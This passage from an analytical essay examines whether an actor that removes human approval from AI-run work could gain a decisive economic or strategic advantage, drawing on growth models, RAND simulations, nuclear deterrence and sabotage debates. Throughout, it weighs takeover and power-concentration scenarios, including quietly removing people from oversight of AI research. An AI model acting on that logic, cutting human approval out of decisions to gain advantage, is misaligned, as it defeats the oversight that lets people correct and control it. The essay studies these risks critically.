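When σ is 0.5, this is 1 / (1 − s). Software is about 2% of US output, so free and unlimited software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. If AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, output would rise by half. The formula is Amdahl's law again, with shares of output in place of shares of time.

The result depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti now use 0.3, which means unlimited cognitive work would add less than a fifth to output. At 0.75 it would more than triple output, and at 1 or above the gain would have no limit. In an earlier draft, they gave evidence for a low value. Studies of how easily machines replace workers typically find about 0.5. The share of American business income that goes to computers also fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. This fits a low σ,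 because when tasks cannot easily replace one another, people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever becomes abundant.

These gains are measured against today's economy. A defector's lead over a rival with equally good AI is smaller. Suppose AI makes the rival's people ten times as productive at the tasks in question, while the defector can do unlimited amounts of them. With σ at 0.5, their outputs compare as follows:

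| Tasks that AI helps with | Share of output | Rival's output (today = 1) | Defector's output | Defector's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.018 | 1.020 | 0.2% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.43 | 1.50 | 5% |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 2.9 times |

The table describes whole economies. A single firm can also grow by taking its rivals' customers, but a defector that took over the entire software industry would account for only about 2% of the economy, and less if its prices fell.

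### What if AI strengthens every link at once?

Critics reply that this calculation fits a machine that does one job, while AI is becoming able to do most jobs. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. It forecasts that robots will match people at general work by about 2030 and that economic growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. After that, shortages of things like energy would limit output.

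Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat new ideas as a single stock that improves all tasks together. Coey argues that companies would instead aim their research at whatever was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. Coey also points out that their model has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment, but concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

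Production could also change to use more of what is abundant. In 2025, Matthew Barnett estimated the effect of a thousandfold increase in the supply of work that people can do remotely, which makes up about a third of all tasks. Output would rise 300-fold if remote work could easily replace other work. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, it would rise only 1.5 to 3 times, and the higher figure depended on office workers moving into the jobs that AI could not do.

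The 300-fold estimate rests largely on data from the pandemic, when about a third of workers went online. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that the jobs that moved online were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about the rest. It then models an economy of accountants and bricklayers, whose jobs both combine remote and hands-on work. Output grows about fiftyfold in one version, because nearly all resources shift to accounting, but stalls at 2.3 times its starting level in another. The two versions look much the same at first, so we cannot tell from today's data which is closer to the truth.

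Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would explode if machines eventually did every task. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The dispute is therefore mostly about when this would happen. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI* (2026) predicts that the effect on total growth will look modest for years, perhaps a couple of decades.

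Time matters to the defector because, if machines did everything except approve decisions, human approval would be a weak link in every industry at once. As the last row of the table shows, a rival that kept people in every decision could then fall far behind overall, even though it lost very little while AI did only software.

### Breaking a chain takes less than strengthening it

In a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because damage to one link can be very harmful. An AI superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In slides for a talk, Jones gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because of one faulty seal.

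In the same formula, with σ at 0.5, unlimited software adds 2% to output. If an attack cut the supply of software to a tenth of its normal level, output would fall by 15%, and at a hundredth it would fall by two-thirds. Real losses would depend on how long the disruption lasted and how well people improvised, but a country clearly has far more to lose from the failure of its software than to gain from having more of it.

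A narrow lead may therefore be enough to do great harm even when it is not enough to get rich. A defector could threaten such harm but would have trouble using the threats to take control, because rivals with equally good AI can make the same threats, and attacks can spread to the attacker's own suppliers, banks and customers. According to an interest.co.nz article about Anthropic's Mythos model, even the country with the most advanced AI will not be immune to the risks it creates.

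### Two kinds of decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". He mainly had in mind a project whose AI improves too quickly for anyone else to respond.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) defines an economic counterpart. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself, so the income gap keeps widening and the follower cannot close it in time to matter. Such a leader has the resources to dominate but may not want to, and Sytsma leaves open whether economic superiority would give it political or military control.

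Sytsma models two blocs that compete in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any economically valuable task a person can. The competition settles into one of two regimes. In convergence, the follower copies, invests and catches up. In compounding, the lead grows faster than the follower can erode it. Three loops can cause compounding:

- Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI.
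- Wider use of AI generates experience and data that improve it, and better AI then finds wider use.
- Higher income pays for more chips and data centres, which allow more use of AI and so raise income again.

The loop between use and quality shows how the threshold works. Let a be the rate at which a lead in quality fades by itself, and b the rate at which a lead in use fades. Let β measure how much wider use improves quality, and ρ how much better quality widens use. If chips are plentiful, the lead compounds when:

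β × ρ > a × b

Suppose both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, which would halve them in about three and a half years. The right-hand side is then 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.81 and the leader pulls away. If both are 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the follower catches up.

About 80% of 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions ended in compounding. In about half, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma let the effect of a technology lead on itself vary evenly from −0.30, where the lead fades quickly, to 0.50, where it grows quickly. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so most runs had a self-reinforcing lead built in. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap, 96% had a self-reinforcing lead.

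Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour, which removes the human weak links that Jones and Tonetti consider so important. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible. The simulations are good evidence that compounding could happen without self-improving AI, since 82 runs reached the hundredfold gap that way, but they provide little evidence of how likely it is.

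### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a leading country might come to dominate through economic growth alone. Under ordinary growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if growth accelerates as an economy gets larger, the leading country grows faster than the others, and its share of the world economy keeps rising.

To see why, suppose two countries follow the same path, but one started a little earlier. The table gives the size of the leader's economy relative to the follower's.

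| Time for output to double | Leader is three months ahead | Leader is one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 35 years (about today's US rate) | 0.5% larger | 2% larger |
| 1 year | 19% larger | 2 times as large |
| 1 month | 8 times as large | About 4,000 times as large |

A delay that hardly matters today could therefore become decisive if output doubled every month. Nobody knows whether factories, mines and power stations could grow that fast. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion, but questions the growth theory behind forecasts of such fast growth and predicts far slower growth than Davidson does.

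The leader would also have to keep growing without help from the countries it was leaving behind. If those countries owned minerals or machines that it could not replace, they could charge high prices for them and share in its growth. Followers could also catch up once the leader ran into physical limits, unless it had already claimed the remaining resources. On the other hand, rivals would have no obvious moment to resist, because no single year of faster growth would look like an attack. To build a hundredfold lead in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than its rivals every year.

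### Four routes from a niche to general power

A defector that made huge profits from trading could buy chips, companies and political influence. But those profits would be small compared with the cost of gaining general power. Jane Street's record trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025 would have paid for about a tenth of the world's yearly spending on cloud infrastructure, which Sytsma puts at roughly $410 billion. Trading profits are also hard to scale up, because a trader who buys more of an underpriced share pushes its price up. The defector would most likely fail when it tried to turn money into control, because owners can refuse to sell, and governments can block a purchase, tax the profits or freeze the accounts.

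A state with a large lead in hacking could steal rivals' designs, read their messages and threaten their power grids. Attackers probably have the advantage for now, but access to a network seldom lasts. Victims can disconnect their systems, restore them from backups and strike back by other means. Disrupting a country for a few weeks is therefore much easier than making it obey for years. Cyber attacks would be more useful to support another route to a general advantage, for example by delaying a rival's AI research while the attacker moved ahead.

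**AI research** is the most plausible route, because better AI can help with all the others. If removing people from research started a loop of accelerating AI progress, the defector could use the resulting AI in trading, hacking, weapons and industry at the same time. The defector would most likely get stuck at physical production, which requires robots, factories and power stations. Building them would give rivals time to develop or steal similar AI. A company would also need its government's permission, since the government can seize a data centre or order it to close.

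An army that acted at machine speed might win quickly enough to dictate terms, if it had enough munitions and troops. But a nuclear-armed opponent facing total defeat could still retaliate.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

A state can deter a nuclear attack without being faster than the attacker, as long as it convinces the attacker that some of its weapons would survive and reach their targets. To escape retaliation, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at the first attempt. Suppose a state has 300 warheads, and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker stops all 300 only about 5% of the time, and on average three get through.

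The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he suggests that better sensors could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable nuclear forces, and missile defences could stop any surviving missiles. He compares the gap he expects in military technology to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when a better-equipped American-led coalition destroyed thousands of Iraqi tanks and lost only a few dozen of its own.

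Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however. Aschenbrenner's scenario would require several new weapons to work together, in secret and on a huge scale, with no realistic rehearsal. An attacker might find a common weakness, such as a flaw in the command system, that would disable every warhead at once. But it could hardly be sure of this in advance, and if it were wrong, it could lose several cities. A state that feared losing its deterrent could also prepare to launch at the first warning, which would make an accidental war more likely.

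Nuclear weapons are much less useful against an opponent that simply grows richer. A government could not credibly threaten nuclear war because a rival's economy had doubled again. The Soviet Union still had tens of thousands of warheads when it collapsed in 1991. Deterrence therefore protects rivals better against the weapons route than against the slow gain in power that Davidson describes.

### Rivals can copy the AI or defect in turn

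A rival with equally good AI can catch up with a defector by dropping human approval too. In simulations, Sytsma assumes that a lead in AI use takes two to eight years to halve, based partly on how fast smartphones spread. A company that already runs the same AI could change its approval rules in a day, then spend perhaps months reorganising the work around them.

Those months matter more the faster the leader is growing. If output doubles every year, a rival that follows three months later is 16% behind, which it could tolerate in most fields. If AI research were doubling its output every month, the rival would have only an eighth of the leader's output, and waiting to see whether the defector succeeded could be a serious mistake.

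Some rivals would not remove humans from their decisions even if they could. A democracy might refuse to let AI start a war, and a company might be unable to remove people without breaking the law. The defector could then keep its lead, but only because its rivals preferred to accept the disadvantage. They could still respond in other ways, such as pooling their resources or restricting the defector's access to chips.

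Sytsma tested restrictions of this kind, starting them once the leader had five times the follower's income. The follower slowed the leader's learning and investment and limited its supply of advanced hardware. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-improving AI, but in only about 12% of runs with it. Starting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. A follower that waits for proof of a runaway lead may therefore act too late to stop it.

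### Attacking before the lead matures

A state that expected to lose permanently might attack while it still could. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat already limits any attempt at dominance through AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for superintelligence, first by spying and covert cyber attacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres.

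Data centres are large, hard to hide and easy to damage, as the attacks on those in the Gulf early in the Iran war suggest. But rivals would also have to know when to act. Satellites can show a new data centre and its power supply, but not whether people still approve what the AI inside it does. A defector could remove its human researchers without any visible change. Rivals might miss this, or mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and start a war over it.

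Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and his co-authors believe superintelligence could be decisive. Aschenbrenner therefore wants the United States to win the race by enough to use some of its lead for safety work, but Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that an open attempt to win would fail because it would provoke sabotage.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose and that its dangers grow as the expected advantage becomes more decisive. If superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, rivals would have strong reasons to attack before it was finished. Haste would make its builders more likely to lose control of it. Even if they kept control, they might hold too much power for democratic institutions to restrain them.

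This argument is strongest when the race is long and visible and the rivals are nuclear powers. It is weaker if one side can get far enough ahead in secret, or if its rivals don't believe a decisive advantage is possible until the lead is too large to stop. It also assumes that governments would see the danger to themselves and act on it. A leader that expected its rivals to hesitate might still risk trying to pull ahead, and removing people from AI research would be one of the least visible ways to start.
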